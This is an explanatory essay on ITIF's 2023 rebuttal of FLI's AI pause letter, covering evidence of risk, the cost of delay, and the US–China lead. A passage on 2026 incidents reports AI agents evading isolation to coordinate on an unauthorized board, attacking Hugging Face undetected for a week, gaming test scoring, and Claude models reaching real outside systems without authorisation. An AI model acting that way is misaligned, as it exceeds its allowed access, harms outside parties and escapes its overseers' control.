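# ITIF's 2023 case against the AI pause letter

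## What did the pause letter ask for, and how did ITIF answer it?

The pause letter, titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from new technology. It asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. FLI dated the letter 22 March 2023, and the press reported it widely a week later. On 29 March, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank for technology policy, replied with a short statement, *The Sky Is Not Falling* (2023). He argued that the signatories had no evidence for the danger, that the greater risk was getting AI too late, and that a pause would let China gain an advantage. In an interview soon afterwards, he told policymakers to ignore the call for a pause.

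The dispute began over GPT-4, a large language model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had just released. A large language model is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text how to produce text of its own. FLI's request concerned training runs, the long computations on many specialised chips that companies use to make these models. Once a run is over, people can use the finished model for years without repeating it.

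### The terms of the pause

FLI asked all laboratories to immediately stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". That describes a coordinated pause, which all leading developers, including China's, observe and can check, rather than a unilateral pause, in which only one country's laboratories stop. If the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

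FLI called for the pause because it said laboratories were racing to build systems that even their makers could not "understand, predict, or reliably control". It asked whether society should let machines fill its information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, or develop nonhuman minds that might one day replace people. FLI also cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and argued that this point had come.

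During the six months, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside auditors were to check them. Developers were also to help policymakers set up a system of regulation, including new authorities for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. FLI acknowledged that six months was too short for all of this, but hoped a pause would help create the political will for it.

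*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI*, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published on 31 March 2023, explained that FLI did not seek to halt AI research in general or the use of systems already on the market. ChatGPT would have stayed online, and laboratories could have kept refining GPT-4. FLI urged them to focus on making existing systems more accurate, safe and transparent. It said the pause would bind only "a very small pool of actors", the few developers able to train a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far.

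Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out on the first day that FLI had neither defined the "power" of a model nor explained how anyone would verify a halt. FLI later said that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it did not name one. It also restated its request as a pause on models "larger" than GPT-4, which is a different test because a smaller model can be more capable.

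The names at the top of the letter did much to spread it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, both signed; FLI's staff had consulted them while drafting. Other signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, and three research scientists at Google's DeepMind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign. Kahn counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 two days later. FLI's copy of 5 May has 27,565, and by September 2023 FLI reported more than 30,000. A few of the earliest signatures were fake, which FLI blamed on the letter leaking before FLI was ready to check names.

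### ITIF and its funding

Robert Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006, and Castro joined it a year later. In 2023 Castro directed the Center for Data Innovation, the part of ITIF that issued the statement. The Center has staff in Washington, London and Brussels and, according to its *About the Center*, promotes policies meant to maximise the benefits of data-driven innovation. Castro succeeded Atkinson as president of ITIF on 4 May 2026 (ITIF, 2026).

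ITIF describes itself as an independent, nonprofit and nonpartisan research institute, and lists editorial independence among its standards. Reporters in 2023 described it more bluntly, and ITIF's own website excerpts two of their articles. *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* called the Center "an industry group backed by" Cisco, eBay and Google, and *AI’s Great “Pause” Debate* (2023) called ITIF "industry-funded". Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, described the Center as "reliably pro-Big Tech".

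ITIF publishes the names of supporters who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. In mid-2026 its *Our Supporters* list had 61 entries, including Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cisco, Meta, Microsoft and the chip designer NVIDIA. Five entries are foundations, one is anonymous, and the rest are companies and their trade associations. eBay is not on the list, but a 2026 list doesn't show who gave in 2023. ITIF does not publish amounts, so outsiders cannot work out what share of its budget comes from firms that build AI.

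It is accurate to call ITIF "industry-funded" but less accurate to call it an "industry group", which usually means a trade association that speaks for its members. ITIF is a charity with its own board, and it gets some of its money from outside industry. The Hewlett Foundation's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* page, for instance, records a $100,000 grant in November 2020 for general operating support.

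How much should this count against Castro? Funding is a good reason to check an argument, and it may help to explain which subjects a think tank takes up and which conclusions it never publishes. It cannot make a claim about China or about medicine false. In ITIF's case it is hard even to say what the money adds, because the organisation is open about where it leans: it believes innovation is "almost always a force for good" and wants public policy to err nearly always on the side of promoting it. People who believe that would have opposed the pause letter without a single donor. (Companies presumably like to give to people who believe it.)

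FLI, on the other side of the debate, has the same difficulty. Reuters reported that the Musk Foundation is a major donor to FLI. Musk had broken with OpenAI in 2018, five years before he signed the letter, which would have stopped OpenAI's next big training run. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. SpaceX, which Musk runs, is also on ITIF's 2026 list of supporters, which is a reason not to infer positions directly from a list of donors.

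### What Castro argued

In *The Sky Is Not Falling*, a statement of eight sentences, Castro wrote that fears about out-of-control AI were old, but that the fears themselves were now "out-of-control", a phrase he took from FLI. He called it "outrageous and unfounded" to compare language models such as GPT-4 to human cloning and eugenics. Many of the critics, he wrote, had spent years repeating doomsday scenarios about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at almost any task, and they had "no evidence" that advanced language models posed an unprecedented existential risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. FLI did not use that term in the body of its letter, but its question about "loss of control of our civilization" means much the same thing.

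The rest of the statement concerns AI's benefits. "Skynet is not on the horizon", Castro wrote, referring to the machine network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He expected large social and economic gains, and he wanted the United States and its allies to keep pursuing "all branches of AI research" rather than pause and let China get ahead. For most people, he argued, the risk was that AI would arrive too slowly, which would mean worse health care, less progress on climate change, and more injuries at work and on the roads. Benefits lost because a technology arrives later than it could have are called the cost of delay. Castro closed by saying he worried less about AI systems becoming self-aware than about lawmakers remaining unaware of what AI could do. He introduced the idea of self-awareness himself; FLI had written of "digital minds" that people might fail to control,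 but had not claimed that they would be conscious.

A fuller version followed in the newsletter of James Pethokoukis, a policy writer who favours faster technological progress. In *No to the AI Pause*, Pethokoukis (2023) asked how the pandemic would have gone if someone had paused mRNA vaccine research in the late 2010s, and feared that a six-month halt to AI work would become permanent. Below the essay, he printed five questions to Castro, who had published *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* that February.

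In the interview, unlike in the statement, Castro explained the reasoning he was rejecting. Earlier language models had gained abilities that their makers did not predict, such as arithmetic, so the signatories inferred that later models might gain dangerous abilities that their makers could not control. Castro replied that Musk had been wrong almost a decade earlier, when he warned that AI research risked "summoning the demon", and was wrong now. He said AI was "neither alive nor magic" and that steady progress in computing was a long way from a machine becoming self-aware. He added that people had also panicked about gas lighting, railroads and electricity, a pattern ITIF later covered in a full report.

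He then gave three reasons why stopping would be a mistake even so:

- China would not stop "under no scenario", as he put it, so other countries that halted on their own would only put themselves at a disadvantage.
- Work on the risks of AI could proceed in parallel with development, and indeed the two "should go hand-in-hand".
- Slowing development would above all delay the use of AI in areas such as health care and education.

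Castro's first reason explains why he argued against a unilateral pause when FLI had asked for a coordinated one. He did not think a coordinated pause was possible. FLI answered in its FAQ that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. The second reason is new, and it softens the tone of the statement, since there is no point in working on risks that do not exist. Elsewhere in the interview, Castro accepted that some risks were real. For example, he called worry about biased systems legitimate, though he expected companies to deal with bias out of self-interest, because a bank that lends on biased predictions loses money.

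Others opposed the letter on grounds similar to ITIF's. Richards (2023), for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that undemocratic rivals would use a pause to get ahead. Orrell, Thierer and Meserole, in the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, stressed the medical advances a pause would delay and the laws already in force. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* added that a government ban would be legally doubtful and hard to enforce. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, objected for nearly the opposite reason. In Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem* (2023), she called talk of an AI takeover "a large distraction and a sales technique" that flatters the companies building the models. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, she and her co-authors called for regulation aimed at the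 harms AI was already doing.

### Cloning and eugenics

Castro said in the interview that the letter went "so far as to compare" language models to human cloning and eugenics, a charge he had already made in the statement. Readers can check this charge against the letter's text, without any evidence about AI.

Neither word appears in the main text. Near the end, FLI wrote: "Society has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects on society ..." A footnote to the first sentence gives four examples: human cloning, human germline modification (changes to DNA that children inherit), gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them) and eugenics.

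FLI did make a comparison, since the word "other" puts AI among the technologies that could do catastrophic harm. But FLI was citing precedents for stopping, which does not imply that training a language model is morally akin to forced sterilisation, the reading that would justify the word "outrageous". Castro also said the comparison was with GPT-4, although FLI wanted to keep GPT-4 and pause only what came after it. He chose the two most lurid of the four examples and left out gain-of-function research. That is by far the closest parallel, since it is legitimate science that worries people because of what might escape from the laboratory.

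Still, FLI left itself open to the charge. Eugenics was more a social programme than a technology, and the societies that gave it up did so because they came to see it as wrong, not to wait for better safety protocols. That makes it a bad example of what the footnote was meant to illustrate. FLI used a far better one in its FAQ: in the 1970s, scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA over possible hazards, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on rules, and then resumed work. If the footnote had used that example, Castro would have had little to be outraged about. His charge accurately describes the footnote's wording but is unfair about its purpose. Whether his other adjective, "unfounded", is fair depends on whether advanced AI belongs among potentially catastrophic technologies.

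## Was the danger unproven, and was delay the greater risk?

ITIF published its first long answer to the pause letter on 1 May 2023, a month after the letter became news. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro argued that people were reacting to generative AI (AI that produces text, images or music) much as earlier generations had reacted to cheap novels, records and films. They expected the new fears to fade as the old ones had.

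### The tech panic cycle

Grady and Castro describe a "tech panic cycle" with four stages. In "Trusting Beginnings", only inventors and specialists know the technology, and critics warn of harms that nobody has yet observed. In "Rising Panic", journalists, threatened industries and politicians repeat and inflate the warnings, and the stage ends in a "height of hysteria". In "Deflating Fears", the public gets used to the technology and finds it useful. In "Moving On", people laugh at the old predictions, and the critics turn to newer concerns.

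The report supports this with the cases of novels, the phonograph and film. Newspapers blamed novels for suicides, and one American paper reported that an eleven-year-old had gone to an asylum after repeating lines from a dime novel. After the phonograph came, the composer John Philip Sousa warned that singing would decline, a Heidelberg physician blamed the jazz age for tooth decay, and in 1942 the American musicians' union banned its members from making records. Herbert Samuel, Britain's home secretary, blamed the cinema for juvenile delinquency in 1916, but in 1932, holding the same office again, he told Parliament that it probably prevented more crime than it caused.

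Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the Rising Panic stage of their cycle, "not yet at the height of hysteria", and treated the pause letter as a symptom of that panic. They called its signatories "alarmists", said FLI's question about nonhuman minds echoed earlier panics, and noted that Musk had set up a rival AI laboratory within a month. They advised policymakers to "hit pause" instead on new laws aimed at generative AI until the cycle reached its last stage.

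Grady and Castro's history of past alarms is a good reminder that public alarm about a new technology is weak evidence of danger. It cannot show how often such alarms are false, because they chose three creative media about which the fears had faded. Early alarms about leaded petrol and asbestos were right. FLI was also worried about systems that act by themselves, which novels and films don't do.

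A worse problem with the advice to wait is that nobody can tell during a panic which stage it has reached, because only later events show whether the alarm was justified. If a danger is real, the fears do not fade and the "Moving On" stage never comes, so a legislature that followed the advice would wait longest when it most needed to act.

Grady and Castro anticipated part of this objection. They accept that many people in the past had legitimate concerns, and explain that feared harms often failed to appear because "society and markets often adapted". But in their own cases, people adapted partly by making new rules during the panic. The musicians' union gave up its recording ban in return for royalties, and Grady and Castro say concerns about age ratings for films still have merit.

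### Two more ITIF answers from 2023

In May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. David Moschella, a fellow at ITIF, replied in June with *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023). He listed twelve common fears about AI and answered each briefly. Most of the answers concern issues such as jobs, bias and privacy, and these answers are moderate. He wanted existing laws applied first and thought audits and review boards could help.

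Moschella was much more confident about the two fears that matter most for the pause letter. He wrote that machine intelligence would not surpass that of humans "for a very long time, if ever", and that there would be "plenty of time to gauge the best path forward". The idea of AI turning against people, he wrote, "remains the stuff of science fiction". He gave no evidence for his forecast, although he faulted the signatories for offering none for theirs.

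After only three and a half years, nobody can yet call the forecast false. By late 2026 the best systems were doing expert work in mathematics and programming, but they did not surpass people at everything. In September 2026 Castro described systems that perform impressive professional and scientific tasks but struggle in open-ended real-world settings. Moschella could also point to a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers, cited in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up the current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. However, that survey predates much of the recent progress and does not rule out other approaches. The promise of plenty of time has held up poorly. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing at a drastic pace since about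 that summer, and that work on its risks was not keeping up.

ITIF made its most careful statement of the year in December, when policy analyst Hodan Omaar's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* set out three ways a "God-like AI" might cause an existential catastrophe: by accident, through deliberate misuse, or by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers. Omaar compared these fears with the worry that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists had discussed that possibility in print, but the feared disaster did not occur when the collider began running.

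The comparison leaves out the physicists' answer to the worry, which was that for billions of years cosmic rays have struck the Earth with more energy than the collider produces, without destroying it. There is no similar natural evidence about superhuman AI. But Omaar's case did not depend on the collider. She said that the absence of a catastrophe was no reason to ignore potential risks, and that policymakers could not know which experts were right. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would define artificial general intelligence, test for it, and prepare a plan in case somebody built it. That proposal is hard to reconcile with Castro's view that there was no evidence for the fears.

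### Was there "no evidence"?

FLI supported its letter with footnotes citing books and papers on AI risk, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Joseph Carlsmith's paper on whether AI systems might seek power, as well as warnings from the heads of AI laboratories. Nearly all of this was argument about what future systems might do. It included no case of an AI system escaping its makers' control, because there was no serious one to cite in March 2023.

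The charge of "no evidence" therefore depends on what counts as evidence. If only observed harm counts, Castro was close to right in 2023. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also counts modelling, simulations, historical comparison and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. That is the more sensible standard for a harm that might be irreversible. Under it, the arguments in FLI's footnotes need an answer, even if some may be weak.

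By the summer of 2026 there was an incident to examine. In July OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate on an unauthorized message board. By Redwood Research's count, they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. The attack lasted for days. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not learn of the breach until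 a week after it happened.

Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A second search, through about 481 million, found no other case as serious. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

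These incidents bear directly on FLI's claim that developers could not predict or control their own systems. OpenAI did not predict that its agents would organise, and for a week it did not know that they had. The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were doing a hacking exercise, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards in its released models. METR judged that the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. No one found an agent with a plan to harm people, and breaking into a website is far easier than defeating every government on Earth. Informed people still disagree about whether AI will get from one to the other. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".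 Gary Marcus (2026), who had signed the pause letter, dismisses extinction by 2030 as fantasy in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*.

### Castro's case in September 2026

Castro returned to the question on 16 September 2026, in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just left Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making models pursue the goals their makers intend) at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years.

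Castro asked where Hubinger's 10 percent figure came from. He wrote that no AI system has ever tried to eliminate humanity, so there is no record from which to calculate a frequency, and no model converts today's capabilities into a probability of extinction. He is right that the figure is a judgement, and such judgements vary widely. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 10 percent or more. Built In's *Could AI Achieve Superintelligence?* reports that The Economist asked 15 AI experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, about the likelihood of catastrophe. The experts' estimates were almost ten times higher than the superforecasters', and the experts did not change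 them after seeing the other group's answers.

Second, he argues that extinction requires a long chain of events. An AI must become vastly more capable, acquire aims that conflict with human interests, and gain enough autonomy and resources to act on them. People must then fail to detect or contain it, and it must overcome any remaining obstacles. He writes that researchers have demonstrated "pieces of this chain in controlled settings", but that there is little evidence the whole sequence will occur.

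Requiring five steps does lower the probability of the outcome, but how far depends on how likely each step is. If, for illustration, each step has a 20 percent chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole chain has a chance of about 0.03 percent. At 50 percent a step it is about 3 percent, and at 63 percent it reaches Hubinger's 10 percent. The steps also make one another more likely, since a vastly more capable system would be better at gaining access and harder to contain. And "controlled settings" understates that summer's incidents, in which agents reached the computers of real companies.

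In his third argument, Castro suggested that a more capable AI might be better at recognising dangerous actions and following constraints, and that it would give researchers better tools for finding security holes, testing safeguards and studying how models work inside. Some people who want to slow AI down agree with him about the tools but disagree about the order of the work. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan for a long slowdown that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, helped to write. The plan relies on vast numbers of expert-level AIs to do the alignment research, but only after developers have built strong controls and made those AIs honest and cooperative.

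Castro wrote that potentially catastrophic risks "justify research precisely because uncertainty remains", and ITIF sums up his recommendation as evidence-based safeguards in place of a slowdown. But if nobody can put a number on the risk, nobody can show that it is small enough to ignore. The case for a pause then depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Castro puts it on those who would stop development, while the philosopher Toby Ord, whose views appear in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, puts it on those who would impose enormous risks on strangers.

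### The cost of delay

ITIF's other main argument, that delay was the greater risk, does not depend on the danger being imaginary, and Castro had made it for years. He co-wrote a report (ITIF, 2019) against the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold a technology back until its safety is clear, and warned in it that worry about hypothetical worst cases would slow AI down. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) credited AI with having already produced breakthroughs in medicine and climate research.

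Castro was right to expect real gains in health care and road safety, two of the areas he named in March 2023, and those gains are measurable. The 2025 results from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with more than 100,000 women, showed that screening with AI support found 29 percent more breast cancers than standard screening. Waymo's own researchers reported in the same year that, over 56.7 million miles, its driverless taxis had about 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers.

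FLI's pause would not have affected software that reads mammograms or drives cars, because these are specialised systems, not successors to GPT-4. It would also have left every existing model in use. The pause would therefore only have delayed more powerful general models and whatever they made possible. Those benefits could still be large. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. He nonetheless wants to slow the pace, so believing in large benefits does not settle whether delay is the greater risk.

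Amodei's reason also counters Castro's claim that safety work can proceed alongside development. Laboratories have worked on both since 2023, but that is enough only if safety work keeps up, and Amodei no longer thinks it does. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, adds that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Castro can reply that researchers learn about the faults of powerful models by studying those models. The incidents of 2026 fit both views, since researchers learned a lot about how agents misbehave but learned it from a real break-in.

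### A break-even example

A rough calculation shows what the two sides would have to disagree about. The inputs are assumptions for illustration, not estimates. About 60 million people die each year. If later AI would eventually prevent 1 percent of those deaths, or 600,000 a year, and a six-month pause delayed this benefit by six months, 300,000 more people would die.

Extinction would kill all 8 billion people alive, so the pause breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by 300,000 divided by 8 billion, which is 0.00375 percentage points, or about one chance in 27,000. For someone who accepts Hubinger's 10 percent, the pause needs to remove only about one part in 2,700 of the risk. But someone who thinks the whole risk is one in a million should reject the pause even if it removed all of it.

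Every input to this calculation is open to dispute, though the threshold looks tiny, which seems to favour FLI, and it would be smaller still if future generations were counted. If AI would prevent 10 percent of deaths, the delay would lose 3 million lives and the threshold would be ten times higher. If laboratories spent the pause preparing and then caught up quickly, the delay would be shorter than six months and fewer lives would be lost, but there would also be less extra time for safety work. Castro would object that a change of 0.00375 points is meaningless in a probability that nobody can measure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects treating the risk as a fixed roll of the dice because he thinks its size depends on how people build and govern AI.

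The most important question is how much a six-month pause would lower the risk, and it might not lower it at all. FLI had admitted that six months was too short for the work it wanted done. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay gives society more time to prepare, but the plan he helped write would spread development over many years, perhaps a decade. A pause could even raise the risk. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that developers can take costly precautions only while they are ahead, so a halt by the leading companies would let the others catch up and push everyone towards riskier choices.

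## Would a pause have given China an advantage?

Decker warned that a halt by the leading companies would let other companies catch up. Castro had applied the same reasoning to countries a day after ITIF's statement, when he told the Boston Globe that "Russia's not going to stop; China's not going to stop". ITIF's *MIT scientists, tech leaders call for pause in artificial intelligence deployments* (2023) quotes the remark. He added that no global body could just shut the work down.

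Castro argued that China would not stop under any scenario, so a pause would be unilateral. He said this would shrink the American lead, meaning the number of months by which the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, and that a smaller lead would harm the United States and its allies. He made this argument in a sentence or two, and others made it at greater length.

### The case before the Senate

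The objection was widespread that week. Meyer quoted the technology investor Daniel Petre, who asked whether anyone really thought the Chinese would stop if OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google magically did. Senator Mike Rounds, the top Republican on the Senate's AI caucus, raised national security on the day the letter became news, according to Fox News' *Musk's push to halt AI development makes no sense*. In April 2023, he asked witnesses at a Senate Armed Services subcommittee hearing whether the United States should expect its competitors to take a break.

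Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, told senators that a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" to broker, Fox News reported. This is a better argument than Castro's because it does not depend on knowing what Chinese leaders want. If nobody can check whether China is keeping a promise to stop, a coordinated pause may become a unilateral one even after China has signed. But Matheny disagreed with ITIF on regulation. At the same hearing, he urged senators to require licences for new models and to restrict open models that people might misuse.

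Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir, thought a pause could help China, saying that "ceding our nascent advantage here may not be wise". Beijing had already said that generative models must display socialist characteristics and must not enable the overthrow of the state. Sankar thought it would be "highly problematic" if models with such constraints became the world standard. Josh Lospinoso, who ran the defence technology company Shift5, agreed that a pause would hand leadership on ethics and norms to adversaries.

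### Would China have refused?

Sankar treated China's rules for generative AI as a threat, but others saw them as a sign of caution. Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, called them "much more restrictive than anything the United States or Europe is imagining", and doubted that there was a race at all. Robert Wright quoted Klein in Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, an essay against what Wright called the "Because China" argument. Wright added that the Chinese government had reason to be cautious because it prizes social stability, and AI could help small groups to organise dissent, overwhelm censors or hack infrastructure.

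But the rules regulate products rather than training. The final version, in force since August 2023, covers services offered to the public in mainland China and exempts in-house research and development. A Chinese company could therefore train a model far larger than GPT-4 without breaking the rules, provided it did not offer the model to the public. FLI's pause would instead have stopped the next big training runs and left existing products alone. Wright partly conceded this point when he wrote that Beijing might want to keep research under central control rather than slow it. The rules show that China will accept some commercial cost to keep control, but this is only weak evidence against the "under no scenario" claim.

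Chinese interest in AI safety has grown since. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it from a small group of scientists in the late 2010s to the 2023 Bletchley Park summit in Britain, where senior Chinese figures took part. Their presence made safety a possible policy priority in China, though it ranked below economic growth.

In September 2026 the Chinese government at first reacted with hostility to calls for a slowdown from the heads of leading American laboratories. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo was milder a day later. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he spoke of promptly strengthening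 safeguards so that AI does not get out of control, gave development and security equal weight, and mentioned a new version of China's AI safety framework, published that Monday. He wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for any global arrangement.

Guo neither accepted a slowdown nor ruled one out. He was answering journalists at a daily briefing, where he could have refused without consequence but a commitment would have been astonishing. Castro's prediction has held so far in that China has not stopped, but nobody has tested it by offering a pause in which American laboratories would stop too.

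### A pause that includes China

Castro argued against a unilateral pause, which FLI had not called for. Scott Alexander complains about the habit of answering pause proposals this way in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined dialogue on Astral Codex Ten. The supporter repeatedly explains that China would have to join the pause, but the opponent keeps denouncing a unilateral one. Alexander writes that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and quotes the campaign group PauseAI as saying that its proposed treaty "also needs to be signed by China".

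That is a fair description of the pause movement in 2026, but it is too generous to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2023. FLI wrote an open letter that year and had no way to bring Chinese laboratories into the pause. Its assurance that nobody could catch up in six months makes sense only if other countries carry on. Castro had some reason to consider what would happen if only the laboratories that read the letter complied.

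Alexander's supporter also answers Matheny that each country could monitor the other's data centres, which the supporter thinks would be less intrusive than monitoring nuclear weapons. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips in one or a few places, and these are easier to find than a laptop. The supporter adds that China has more reason than America to stop because it is losing the race. This is less convincing, because a freeze would also keep China in second place, and a government that suspected the leader of wanting that might prefer to continue development.

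### How much of the lead would six months cost?

Suppose, then, that China does carry on. A simple formula gives the lead after the pause:

lead after the pause = L − P × (1 − c)

L is the lead in months before the pause, P is the length of the pause, and c is the share of the follower's progress that depends on copying the leader. If c is zero, the follower gains a full month for every month the leader pauses. If c is 0.5, it gains only half a month, because the leader is producing nothing new to copy.

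Assuming a US lead of 12 months, a six-month pause would reduce it to 6 months if c is zero and to 9 if c is 0.5. With a lead of only 4 months, the same pause would leave the United States 2 months behind if c is zero and 1 month ahead if c is 0.5. FLI and Castro could therefore both be right. FLI's claim that nobody would catch up is true whenever the lead is long enough, and Castro's claim that China would gain is true whenever c is less than one.

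In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Alexander summarised a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous. He wrote that if the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the right length for a pause is 1.9999 years. This "surgical pause" would start just before dangerous systems arrive, when researchers have the best models to study, and end just before China catches up. On that view, a six-month pause starting in March 2023 was arbitrary in both length and timing. Alexander reports that the debate's organisers could find nobody to defend FLI's version.

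The formula leaves several things out. Most people in the debate thought companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, in which case a pause in 2023 would have reduced the lead little or not at all. The leaders could also use better chips after a pause to make up the lost progress in a sudden jump. Alexander regards such a jump as dangerous, but it would help restore the lead. Nora Belrose, who argued against pausing, expected losses that the formula also omits. She thought researchers would move to countries that had not paused, and those countries' governments would invest more to get ahead while they could.

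A single number also oversimplifies copying. A Chinese laboratory eight months behind could keep learning from existing American models throughout a six-month pause, since they would still be better than its own. If the pause is shorter than the American lead, c is probably closer to zero than we would expect from China's dependence on American models.

### How large has the lead been?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match American models' scores. On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The Chinese lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

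The gap can change quickly. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145 in July 2025, four months after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored no higher than Qwen3 that December, and by then Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154. Qwen3's score has a margin of error of about three points either way. The frontier rose by about 20 points in the 14 months to August 2025, so three points is equal to about two months of progress.

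The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, about eight months behind the American frontier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. CAISI used a method from educational testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. It assumed that the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

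DeepSeek's own figures put the same model about two months behind. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but it committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some non-public ones, which developers can't train for. The disagreement makes a surgical pause hard to plan. If the lead is eight months, a six-month pause leaves a two-month lead even when c is zero, but if the lead is only two months, the same pause with c at zero puts China four months ahead.

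Later tests in 2026 gave shorter gaps. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about level with an OpenAI model from the previous December, which implies a lag of six months. On hacking tasks it matched an American model only four months older. In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought it could narrow the gap to within "weeks". On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

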